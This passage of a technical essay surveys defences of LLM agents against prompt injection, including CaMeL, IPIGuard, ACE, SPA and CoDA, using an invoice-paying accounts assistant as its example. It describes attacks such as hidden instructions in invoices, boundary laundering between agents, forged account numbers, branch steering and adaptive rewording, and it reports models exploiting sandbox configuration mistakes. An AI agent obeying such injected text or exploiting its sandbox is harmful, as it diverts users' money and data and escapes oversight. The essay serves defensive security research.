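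Limiting the tools available in each task is often the easiest improvement. Understanding a travel request only requires reading files and adding to the notes, so ProcLLM could block changes to `solver.py` during that task without making the result worse. It would allow those changes only in the tasks that query the flight and hotel databases. This rule also belongs in the monitor rather than the prompt.

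If a step does need code, a sandbox can limit what the code affects. The sandbox should have no network connection and contain only the files the step requires, and the agent's software should delete it afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives some evidence that this works. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations of its pre-release models and, in those run inside its sandbox tooling, found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none compromised outside systems. A sandbox's protection therefore depends on its settings, and a model may find a mistake in them before the developer does. Anthropic also added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the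 action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A sandbox doesn't make the step's result correct. Suppose the model writes a program to add up the lines of an invoice, and the accounts assistant runs it in a sealed sandbox, but it returns £14,500 instead of £1,450. The program touches nothing outside the sandbox, the step ends normally, and `pay` receives the wrong amount. The department can catch this by having the monitor compare the total with the purchase order before allowing the payment.

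## What committing to a plan blocks: evidence from injection tests

An outside attacker has fewer options than the model, since they can only supply text for the agent to read. The closest evidence on how well a fixed method library would withstand such text comes from injection tests of plan-first agents, which commit to their steps before they read outside data.

### Why injected text cannot add a step

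Suppose a user asks a plan-first version of the accounts assistant to deal with a new invoice. The agent might begin by writing this program:

```
invoice = read_invoice(document)
name, total = extract(invoice)
supplier = look_up_supplier(name)
if total >= 1000:
    request_approval(supplier, total)
else:
    pay(supplier.account, total)
```

Here `extract` calls a model that reads the invoice and returns only a name and a number. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address and then delete it.

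In a free-form loop, a model that obeyed the injected text would call `search_mail`, `send_mail` and `delete_mail`. In the plan-first agent, the text only goes into the variable `invoice`. The extracting model may be misled by it and return a wrong name, but an interpreter runs the program line by line, and no line sends or deletes mail.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let u be the user's request, e the tool descriptions, r₁ to rₖ the results of the calls so far, and M the model.

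Free-form loop: next call = M(u, e, r₁, …, rₖ)

Plan-first agent: P = M(u, e), then next call = P(r₁, …, rₖ)

The attacker controls some of the tool results. In the loop, those results reach M, which can produce any call. In the plan-first agent, they reach only the program P, which M finished writing before the first result arrived. The program above can make only two sequences of tool calls, one ending in a request for approval and the other in a payment, whatever the invoice says.

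*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, a term from software security. An agent has it if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Hostile data can still affect which branch of the plan runs. For example, if a bill for £14,500 gives its total as £900, the program pays it without approval. The paper calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a violation. The accounts assistant has the same weakness when text in an invoice leads it to use method A instead of method B.

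The argument also depends on each step being a single call. Del Rosario and colleagues note that some plan-first agents hand each step to a ReAct loop, where hostile text can add calls to that step.

### Separating the planner from the data

The best-known agent of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

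1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
3. When the program has to make sense of outside text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. These record where the value came from and who may receive it, as Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks them against a policy for that tool.

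The first three steps protect the control flow, and the fourth protects the data flow. In the accounts department, a policy could require the account number in `pay` to come from the supplier records. If hidden text caused the quarantined model to supply a different number, the interpreter would block the payment.

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark that also supplied cases for the Sapien experiments. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat service, a bank and a travel agency. It includes user tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. The later version that Tiffany and colleagues used has 949 because it has more attacker goals for the office workspace.

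AgentDojo has three main measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated accounts, so an injection can't raise its success rate by fooling a model judge. In 2024, every model that Debenedetti and colleagues tested completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and their attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases.

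In its original 2025 results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No attack succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, which excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in October 2026. They rearranged AgentDojo so that an orchestrator agent hands work to two to four specialised agents. They ran all 949 cases with no defence, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with an extended version called multi-CaMeL.

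| Attack success rate | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policies on values were switched off for these runs, so the improvement comes from protecting the control flow alone. That makes the experiment unusually relevant to task networks. It also shows that the strongest models resist nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks unaided, so AgentDojo is now a weak test of a defence on those models.

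The zeros in the last column don't rule out every attack. AgentDojo's usual attack tells the agent to do an extra job before the user's task, which a fixed plan prevents. The Sapien experiments were a harder test because the attacker already controlled the agent, and some attacks remained possible.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using the CaMeL defence in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

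### When hostile text reaches a planner

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the middle column all used what Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They demonstrate it with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. A database agent fetches the applications from a database that also contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

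The database agent and the orchestrator both keep to their programs, but the orchestrator includes the summary, with the injected instruction, in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treats everything in that request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the instruction and adds a `send_email` call to the program it writes. The system therefore takes a step that the user never asked for, even though each agent has followed its own plan.

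Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in almost any hierarchy of such agents. If agents can include tool results in their requests to one another, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then there is at least one user request for which that data will change the plan. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each request between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and variables that the receiving agent's planner can't see.

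With a fixed library, a simpler remedy would be to let one agent ask another only for a named compound task, such as HandleInvoice with a document as its argument. No free text would then reach a planner. An attacker may still influence which task the first agent asks for if a model picks it after reading hostile text.

### Plans with gaps

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans a graph instead of a program. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means the second call needs the first one's result. For the invoice, the graph would run from `read_invoice` to `look_up_supplier` to `pay`, with the account and the amount marked as unknown. The agent works through the graph in order, and a model fills in the unknown values from earlier results.

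This model reads the outside text directly and can trigger further calls, but only ones that retrieve information. The hidden instruction in the invoice could make the assistant search the mailbox, but not send or delete anything. An and colleagues consider these extra calls safe. That seems too generous for tools that open web pages, because the web address can carry a secret to the attacker, as in the alphabet trick that Willison described.

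IPIGuard also has a defence against attacks that use a tool already in the plan, for example to pay a different account. When the model fills in the values for `pay`, it is prompted to answer any new instruction in the text with a separate tool call. The software doesn't run that call but reports that it succeeded. The model then returns to the real payment, apparently treating the instruction as handled.

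An and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo's 629 cases, using GPT-4o-mini and the benchmark's "important instructions" attack.

| Version of the agent | Successful attacks | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 171 (27.2%) | 68.0% |
| Fixed graph only | 20 (3.2%) | 52.6% |
| Fixed graph and extra reading | 30 (4.8%) | 64.9% |
| Fixed graph and fake calls | 2 (0.3%) | 51.5% |
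| All three | 4 (0.6%) | 69.1% |

The second row is the closest to a strict task network. Settling the calls in advance stopped 151 of the 171 successful attacks without trying to recognise hostile text. It also lowered task completion by about 15 points, most of which the extra reading recovered. Across four kinds of attack, the full system reduced the average attack success rate from 13.2% to 0.7% and raised utility under attack from 54.3% to 58.8%. The six models that An and colleagues used are all from 2024 or 2025, so the size of these effects is now mainly of historical interest.

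IPIGuard guarantees only part of this improvement. The software won't run an unplanned call that changes anything, whatever the text says. But the fake calls work only if the model recognises an instruction as new and puts it in the right place. An invoice that printed the attacker's account number under "payment details" would contain no new instruction to divert.

The planning prompt also encourages broad plans. It warns the model that it can't call new tools later and tells it to include every tool that might provide relevant information. Someone writing a method library for security would try to keep plans narrow.

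### Hostile tool descriptions

CaMeL and IPIGuard show their planners the descriptions of the available tools, which exposes them to dishonest tool providers. Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrate such an attack in *ACE*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. Their target is IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. A user asks for a taxi fare from two apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave out MetroHail, and the user sees only QuickRide's fare.

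ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases:

1. An abstract planner reads only the user's request. It invents the apps it would like to have, such as a fare calculator, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that uses them.
2. A concrete planner matches each invented app to an installed one. It judges every pair separately, so one app's description can't argue against another app. A program then checks whether private data could reach an app without clearance for it.
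3. An orchestrator runs the plan, with each app in its own container.

In the taxi example, ACE calls both QuickRide and MetroHail. Instead of the required number, QuickRide returns an instruction to misreport MetroHail's fare, so the software records an error. MetroHail's fare reaches the user unchanged.

On the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, ACE never ran the attacker's app, whichever model did the planning. It ran an app suited to the user's task in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5 72B. On Agent Security Bench, it ran an attacker's app three times in 2,000 trials. Each time, the concrete planner had chosen the app because its description suited the task, not because of an injection, and Li and colleagues do not count these as violations. The paper gives no task completion rates for the same models without ACE. On a set of LangChain tasks scored on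 their final answers, GPT-4.1 with ACE got between 80% and 95% right.

ACE guarantees that installed apps can't affect the abstract plan, because its planner receives no information about them. Li and colleagues offer no formal proof that their checks on private data are sound, since Python's behaviour is too complex to analyse fully.

For the accounts assistant, ACE would block the supplier directory's demand for an email before every payment, because the abstract planner would never read it. But the concrete planner might still match "find supplier" to that directory, which could then return its operator's account number instead of the supplier's. A method library makes this choice only once, because its bindings fix the tool before deployment.

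### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks tends to make it look better than it is, because the designers can adjust it until it stops those attacks. A real attacker can study the finished defence and adjust the hostile text to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built attacks that do this repeatedly. An algorithm or a person proposes some hostile texts, scores how close each came to success, keeps the best, and uses them to write the next batch.

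Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target, broke 12 published defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences were spotlighting, which marks outside text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the malicious action as a validation step that the agent had to complete before the user's task.

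Later tests found the same pattern, though with smaller effects on strong models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that did well on fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every fixed attack, but newly generated ones succeeded 8.2% of the time. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack from a selection of AgentDojo's original cases succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. New cases succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 cases, in which case CaMeL's 2.5% would be a single successful attack.

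All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were in-band, Narisetty and colleagues' term for defences that work inside the model or on the text it reads. An attacker can search for wording that such a defence mishandles, and is more likely to succeed with more attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on coding tasks in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

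If the plan lacks a step that an attacker needs, rewording the hostile text won't add it, however persuasive the text is. With the invoice program, for example, the hundredth attempt to have the mailbox deleted is no more likely to succeed than the first. This holds only if the interpreter works correctly and hostile text never reaches the planner.

The wording of injected text can still affect every decision a model makes after planning. An attacker can search for text that makes CaMeL's quarantined model return the wrong supplier, gets past IPIGuard's fake calls, or makes ACE's concrete planner prefer a certain app. Even if tests measure a low success rate for such attacks, a better attack may raise it.

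Narisetty and colleagues found that no one had yet run a standard, independent adaptive evaluation of this class of defence. They began by testing Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. A model writes the rules for the task and can loosen them after reading tool results. The attack disguised the malicious action as a routine, pre-authorised step so that this model would permit it.

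| Attack success rate, Qwen2.5-7B | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack did no better overall, but it was a weak test. The researchers wrote a single template by hand and tried it on a small model with eight user tasks in each setting. They suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. In an agent with a fixed method library, no model can widen the rules during a run, so an attacker couldn't use this route however good the wording was.

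Another experiment supports the general idea of checking a model's output in code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but it did not check tool calls.

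### What carries over to a fixed method library

The argument about control flow largely applies to task networks too. It requires only that the permitted sequences of actions be fixed before the agent reads hostile data, and that software outside the model enforce them. An HTN with a fixed library and a monitor meets both conditions. The results for IPIGuard's bare graph and for CaMeL without policies on values are therefore reasonable evidence that such a network would stop most injections that require an extra action.

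| | Plan-first agent | Fixed task network |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the steps | A model, for each request | A person or a model, before deployment |
| What the steps cover | One request | Every approved way to do each task |
| What hostile data can choose | A branch of the program | Any method whose conditions the data can meet |
| An unfamiliar request | The model writes a new plan | The agent refuses or asks a person |

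A library holds methods that a particular request doesn't need, so malicious instructions in an invoice might lead the assistant to use method C and send an email when the user only wanted a bill paid.

On the other hand, a fixed library can keep users from delegating too much. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user left open. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and in 13.9% when the user specified everything. A fixed library can't handle a request to do whatever a message says unless someone has written a method for it.

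A task network doesn't protect values the way CaMeL does. It can require two variables to match, but it doesn't record where a value came from unless the designer adds that. CaMeL's quarantined model answers one question at a time, while the model in the accounts assistant reads the invoice and then proposes all the remaining calls. If an injection in the invoice takes over that model, the attacker may influence every choice the library leaves open.

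The task completion figures are weak evidence of how useful a fixed library would be, because they depend on a model's ability to write a good plan for each new request. They also may not hold for other plan-first tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks performed poorly on its more open-ended tasks.

These tests also don't cover bad plans that the model writes on its own. CaMeL, IPIGuard and ACE all trust the planning model, so whatever it writes becomes the authorised plan. If the model left out the approval step for a large bill, CaMeL's interpreter would run the program as written, unless a policy for `pay` required approval. A monitor enforcing a fixed library would block that payment if only method B accepted large bills.

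## Attacks that leave the plan intact

An attacker who can't add a step to HandleInvoice can still try to exploit its existing steps. A monitor that checks only the order of the calls will allow a theft that uses the right calls in the right order.

### Three attacks on the accounts assistant

| Attack | Calls in the log | What the sender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Forged account | `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `pay` | The account number passed to `pay` |
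| Redirected query | `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `send_mail` | The recipient of the message |
| Skipped approval | `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `pay` | The amount or supplier name that decides between methods A and B |

In the forged account attack, the attacker copies a real supplier's invoice and changes only the bank details. The attack depends on the faulty binding described earlier, which passes the account number printed on the invoice to `pay`. The invoice contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for them finds nothing.

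As with method E, the redirected query goes to an address that the attacker printed on the invoice. The attacker also leaves out the order number so that the assistant uses method C. The attacker then receives whatever the assistant quotes from the supplier's records.

The skipped approval results from the branch steering mentioned in the previous section. If a manager must approve bills of £1,000 or more and all bills from new suppliers, the attacker can print a total below £1,000 or use an established supplier's name to get method A, which skips approval, instead of method B.

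Task networks are open to this attack because of how they handle preconditions. All three methods begin with the same two calls, so a designer could rewrite HandleInvoice as `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier` and a new compound task, Settle. Settle would have one method for each way of finishing, and the agent would choose by testing their preconditions against the current state. By then, `read_invoice` has added facts written by the sender to that state. If s is the state before reading and F(x) is the set of facts extracted from document x, method A applies when its preconditions hold in s ∪ F(x). The sender, who is outside the company, chooses x and can therefore choose the method without changing the permitted sequences.

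Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues introduced the term branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and whose plans have many branches for pop-ups and error messages. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

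The way the plan binds its variables affects how much an attacker can steal with a false total. If the same number selects the method and sets the payment, an attacker who claims £900 gets £900. But if the assistant reads the two numbers separately, the invoice can show £900 in its summary to select the method and £14,500 under "amount due" to set the payment.

### How often these attacks succeed

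In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that change an argument but not the intended action. They adapted AgentDojo to make 144 tasks. The agent attempts each task once with clean data and once with an attacker's text. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call the agent makes. Each cell in this table gives the figure for Qwen3.6-27B first, then the figure for GPT-4o.

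| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1%, 57.6% | 90.3%, 81.9% |
| IPIGuard | 47.9%, 67.4% | 70.8%, 81.9% |
| CaMeL with policies on values | 0.7%, 2.1% | 43.8%, 39.6% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0%, 5.6% | 82.6%, 73.6% |

IPIGuard's fixed graph had stopped most attacks that needed an extra call. Against attacks that leave the plan intact, it halved the success rate with Qwen and didn't reduce it with GPT-4o. CaMeL's policies stopped nearly all of these attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Wang and colleagues' AuthorityFlow has a model decide in advance which sources may determine which facts, then trace each argument to its source. It preserves more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL does, but its protection depends on that model's judgement. With Llama-3.3-70B doing the checking,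 24.3% of attacks succeeded.

Stronger models also accept small changes more readily than large ones. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark called NTBench to measure this. For each task, a language model takes a correct response or tool call and proposes near-target attacks, which keep much of it but make it wrong or harmful. In a banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 starting on 1 April. One injected instruction is to start the payment on 2 April, and another is to set the amount to 51.0. An ordinary benchmark attack on the same task is an instruction to change the user's password.

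Gong and colleagues ran seven models in an ordinary tool loop with no added defence. Each attack had three attempts at each point where the agent read outside data. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded on AgentDojo.

| Model | Ordinary attacks | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
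| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

On the more open-ended AgentDyn tasks, attacks aimed at incorrect results succeeded 16.5–43.4% of the time, compared with 0–6.3% for ordinary attacks. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because an attack aimed at an incorrect result counts as a success as soon as the agent makes the wrong call, while an ordinary attack must achieve its effect in the simulated environment. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to each model might succeed more often.

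A fixed task network would stop some near-target attacks. In one, the agent's task is to star a GitHub repository, and the attack tries to make it delete the repository first. A monitor would block that extra call, but it would allow the payment of 51.0. The published rates don't separate attacks the network would stop from those it would allow.

For branch steering, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a benchmark of 101 tasks. On the 74 attack set-ups that ordinary agents could run, 67 attacks succeeded against a ReAct agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, the plan-first agent of Foerster and colleagues, which has no policies on values. Planning in advance made almost no difference. (Many of these attacks change a value or a destination, so the figures aren't for branches alone.)

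### Labels and how they spread

Information-flow control addresses all three attacks on the accounts assistant by tracking where each value came from and what it may influence. The idea dates from the 1970s, and Girrens and Wang apply it to agents in SPA, a plan-first system from August 2026.

Every value has two labels. Its confidentiality is how secret it is, and its integrity is how far the system trusts it. An invoice might be public and untrusted, while the company's supplier records are confidential and trusted. When a step combines two values, the result takes the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity:

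label(x and y) = (max(Cₓ, Cᵧ), min(Iₓ, Iᵧ))

A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, whichever model wrote it.

Labels also spread through decisions. If a condition depends on untrusted data, SPA treats every step in both branches as untrusted, because that data determines which steps run.

Each tool has a policy that sets the highest confidentiality it may receive and the lowest integrity it accepts. A call to tool f is allowed if

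C(inputs) ≤ C_max(f) and I(inputs) ≥ I_min(f)

where the inputs include the arguments and any conditions the call depends on. Suppose `pay` requires trusted inputs and `look_up_supplier` accepts anything. The invoice program from the previous section would then fare as follows.

| Step | Integrity of its inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the document the user named | Trusted | Allowed; the contents are untrusted |
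| Extract the name and total | Untrusted | Allowed; both values are untrusted |
| Look up the supplier by that name | Untrusted | Allowed; the result is untrusted |
| Test whether the total is at least £1,000 | Untrusted | Both branches become untrusted |
| `pay` | Untrusted | SPA rejects the plan |

SPA treats the account number in this program as untrusted even though it comes from the company's own records. The sender couldn't invent an account number, but did supply the name that the assistant searched for, and so chose whose account came back. Even if the account and amount were trusted, SPA would reject the payment because it comes after a test on an untrusted total, and that test is what allows the approval to be skipped.

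Confidentiality labels help with the redirected query. If `send_mail` may receive only public data, SPA rejects a message that quotes the supplier's confidential records, whoever the recipient is.

### SPA in detail

SPA calls its planning model once for each request. The model writes a plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, have a quarantined model process text, show something to the user, branch, and loop. The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so a checker can determine from the plan alone which values each step depends on. The checker applies the label rules before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, the request fails and the planner can't retry, because it could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed.

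SPA can plan with the descriptions of the installed tools or, like ACE, with abstract tools that a model invents from the user's request alone. In the abstract mode, a later binding stage compares each abstract tool with the installed ones and considers up to three similar candidates. A model then writes code to convert arguments and results between the two formats, and SPA runs this code in a restricted interpreter. If an abstract tool has no match, the request fails. SPA checks labels after binding, so the checks use the policies of the installed tools.

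SPA also covers attacks planted during one request that take effect during a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks on Monday for an invoice from a company called Acme and on Tuesday says to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Monday, SPA separately saves the invoice's contents, its labels, and the planner's description of its format and meaning. On Tuesday the planner sees only the description, so the hidden instruction can't reach it. The plan can retrieve the contents, but they keep their original labels, so the account number is still untrusted.

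Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacks. They also split each task into two to five successive requests to see whether later requests could safely use earlier results.

| Version of SPA | Single requests: tasks completed | Single requests: attacks that succeeded | Successive requests: tasks completed | Successive requests: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
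| Installed tools, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Installed tools, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Abstract tools, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Abstract tools, label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

The label checks nearly halved task completion. On single requests, they rejected about 53% of plans, usually because a plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to one that required trusted inputs. In abstract mode, about three-quarters of runs failed because the binding stage couldn't match an abstract tool to an installed one. When an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

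These tests provide little evidence of how much security the labels add, because only four of the 949 attacks on single requests succeeded without them. Most AgentDojo attacks need an extra step, which planning in advance already prevents. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the benchmark hardly tests attacks on stored data. Wang and colleagues' results for CaMeL's policies are better evidence that tracking the source of values stops attacks on arguments, and they show a similar drawback.

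### A separate rule for each argument

Part of that drawback arises because SPA judges a whole call by its least trusted input. If the assistant sends a query to a supplier's address on record and quotes the faulty invoice, the address is trusted but the quoted text isn't. In the redirected query, both the address and the text come from the invoice. Since both queries contain untrusted text, SPA has to allow both or reject both.

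*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that any monitor with a single standard for each call has this problem in some settings. Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector (which picks an object) or control (which changes how a tool behaves). A target such as an email recipient must come from a trusted source, while content such as the message body can come from anywhere.

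On AgentDojo, PACT blocked all 27 of the attackers' goals with the three strongest models tested and completed 38.1–46.4% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL blocked the same attacks but completed 28.9–30.9%. The gain in completed tasks is more informative than the security result, which is weak evidence because the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27. PACT assigned these roles automatically, with 87.1% accuracy on 20 real tools. Whoever writes a fixed method library can assign them by hand, once for each tool.

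A trusted source can still supply the wrong value. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, and a check on sources accepts it. Checking sources alone stopped none of 50 such attacks. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with what the user asked for, and it stopped all 50 while allowing all 50 matching ordinary tasks. Requiring each value to appear word for word in the request also stopped every attack, but it rejected 16 of the ordinary tasks. Many requests use a phrase such as "my manager", which IntentFlow can resolve using a directory.

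The benchmark gave IntentFlow the correct interpretation of each request, so the scores measure the check without any errors from misunderstanding the user. In a larger test, IntentFlow blocked all 134 attacks on recipients, file paths and similar arguments. But 24 of 32 attacks on content and related fields succeeded, so an attacker could still put false text in a message to the right person.

### Restricting values during generation

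A monitor checks an argument after the model has written it. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDA, an October 2026 system that restricts argument values while the model is writing them. CoDA works with diffusion language models, which start from random or masked text and refine the whole passage over many steps. At each step, it looks for tool names and sensitive arguments in the current draft and suppresses values the policy doesn't allow. If the policy allows only Alice as a recipient and the draft names Eve, the next draft has to move towards Alice. CoDA checks complete values because a rule that allowed the pieces of "Alice" and "Bob" separately could also allow "Alob".

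The policy is fixed before the agent reads any outside data. Cardei and colleagues compared policies that people specified with policies that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 inferred from the user's request. An automated attacker had 100 attempts at each AgentDojo scenario and used the agent's behaviour in each attempt to improve the next.

| | Hand-specified policies | Model-inferred policies |
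|---|---|---|
| How they were made | A model's draft, which people revised over several rounds | One response from a model, with no revision |
| Successful attacks, banking | 0% | About 10% |
| Successful attacks, Slack, travel and office tasks | 0% | 0% |

The same software enforced both kinds of policy, so the banking attacks succeeded because of what the inferred policies allowed. The hand-specified policies are a best case, since people refined some of them using results from development tests. The department could reasonably put that much work into a method library, because it uses the library for thousands of invoices.

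However, CoDA would not prevent the forged account. In banking tasks, it allows only argument values that appear in the user's request, with some names checked against existing account records. It doesn't support values that the agent first finds in a file or a tool's output, and if it can't work out any allowed values, it leaves the argument unrestricted. When a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an attached file, the account to pay is given in the file and not in the request, so CoDA leaves that argument unrestricted.

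### What a task network needs as well

To resist these attacks, a network needs typed arguments, trusted sources for the sensitive ones, and preconditions that read only trusted state. An argument's type shows its role, such as naming a payee or carrying free text, so the library can specify which sources may fill it. In the accounts department, the purchase order is a suitable source because the company wrote it before the invoice arrived.

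| Method for Settle | Precondition | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | An open order matches, for less than £1,000, from an established supplier | `pay` the order's supplier the order's amount |
| B | An open order matches, for £1,000 or more or from a new supplier | `request_approval`, then `pay` the same supplier and amount |
| C | No open order matches | `send_mail` with a standard query to the supplier's address on record |

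The assistant still has to use the order number on the invoice to find the order. Under SPA's rules, that would make everything afterwards untrusted, so the designer needs to add an exception. Girrens and Wang suggest letting a specific check raise a value's integrity, and in PACT's version the approval applies only to certain arguments. Here, a short program would check that the order is open and that its supplier and amount match the invoice. The method's precondition and the payment must then use that same order. Otherwise, an attacker could pass the check with a small order and get paid for a large one.

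When no trusted record can settle a condition, the agent can ask the user. COBRA, the defence Zingrillo and colleagues propose, fixes constraints for each branch in advance and asks the user for any sensitive value that no trusted source can supply. It asked in 20 of the 22 test cases where it should have. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of the undefended plan-first agent's task completion, but it doesn't verify that a branch's condition is true. If the agent makes a payment on the wrong branch, COBRA can only keep it within that branch's limits.

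With these additions, someone who sends a false invoice can choose which open order to claim, but the money goes to that order's real supplier. The sender can also cause needless queries. If a company with no order and no supplier record sends its first bill, the bill meets method C's precondition, but the assistant has no address on record for the query, so a person has to handle the bill.

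## How replanning widens the limit

When no method fits a bill, the safest response is to hand it to a person, but companies use agents partly to spare people that work. Many agents therefore replan during the run. Whether the new steps stay inside the limit depends on which constraints the new plan must meet.

### Why runs need a new plan

A tool call can fail. If the bank's server times out during `pay`, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. The accounts assistant's information can also go out of date, for example when a colleague cancels an order after the assistant has matched a bill to it. And sometimes the library has no method for a case, such as a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the company.

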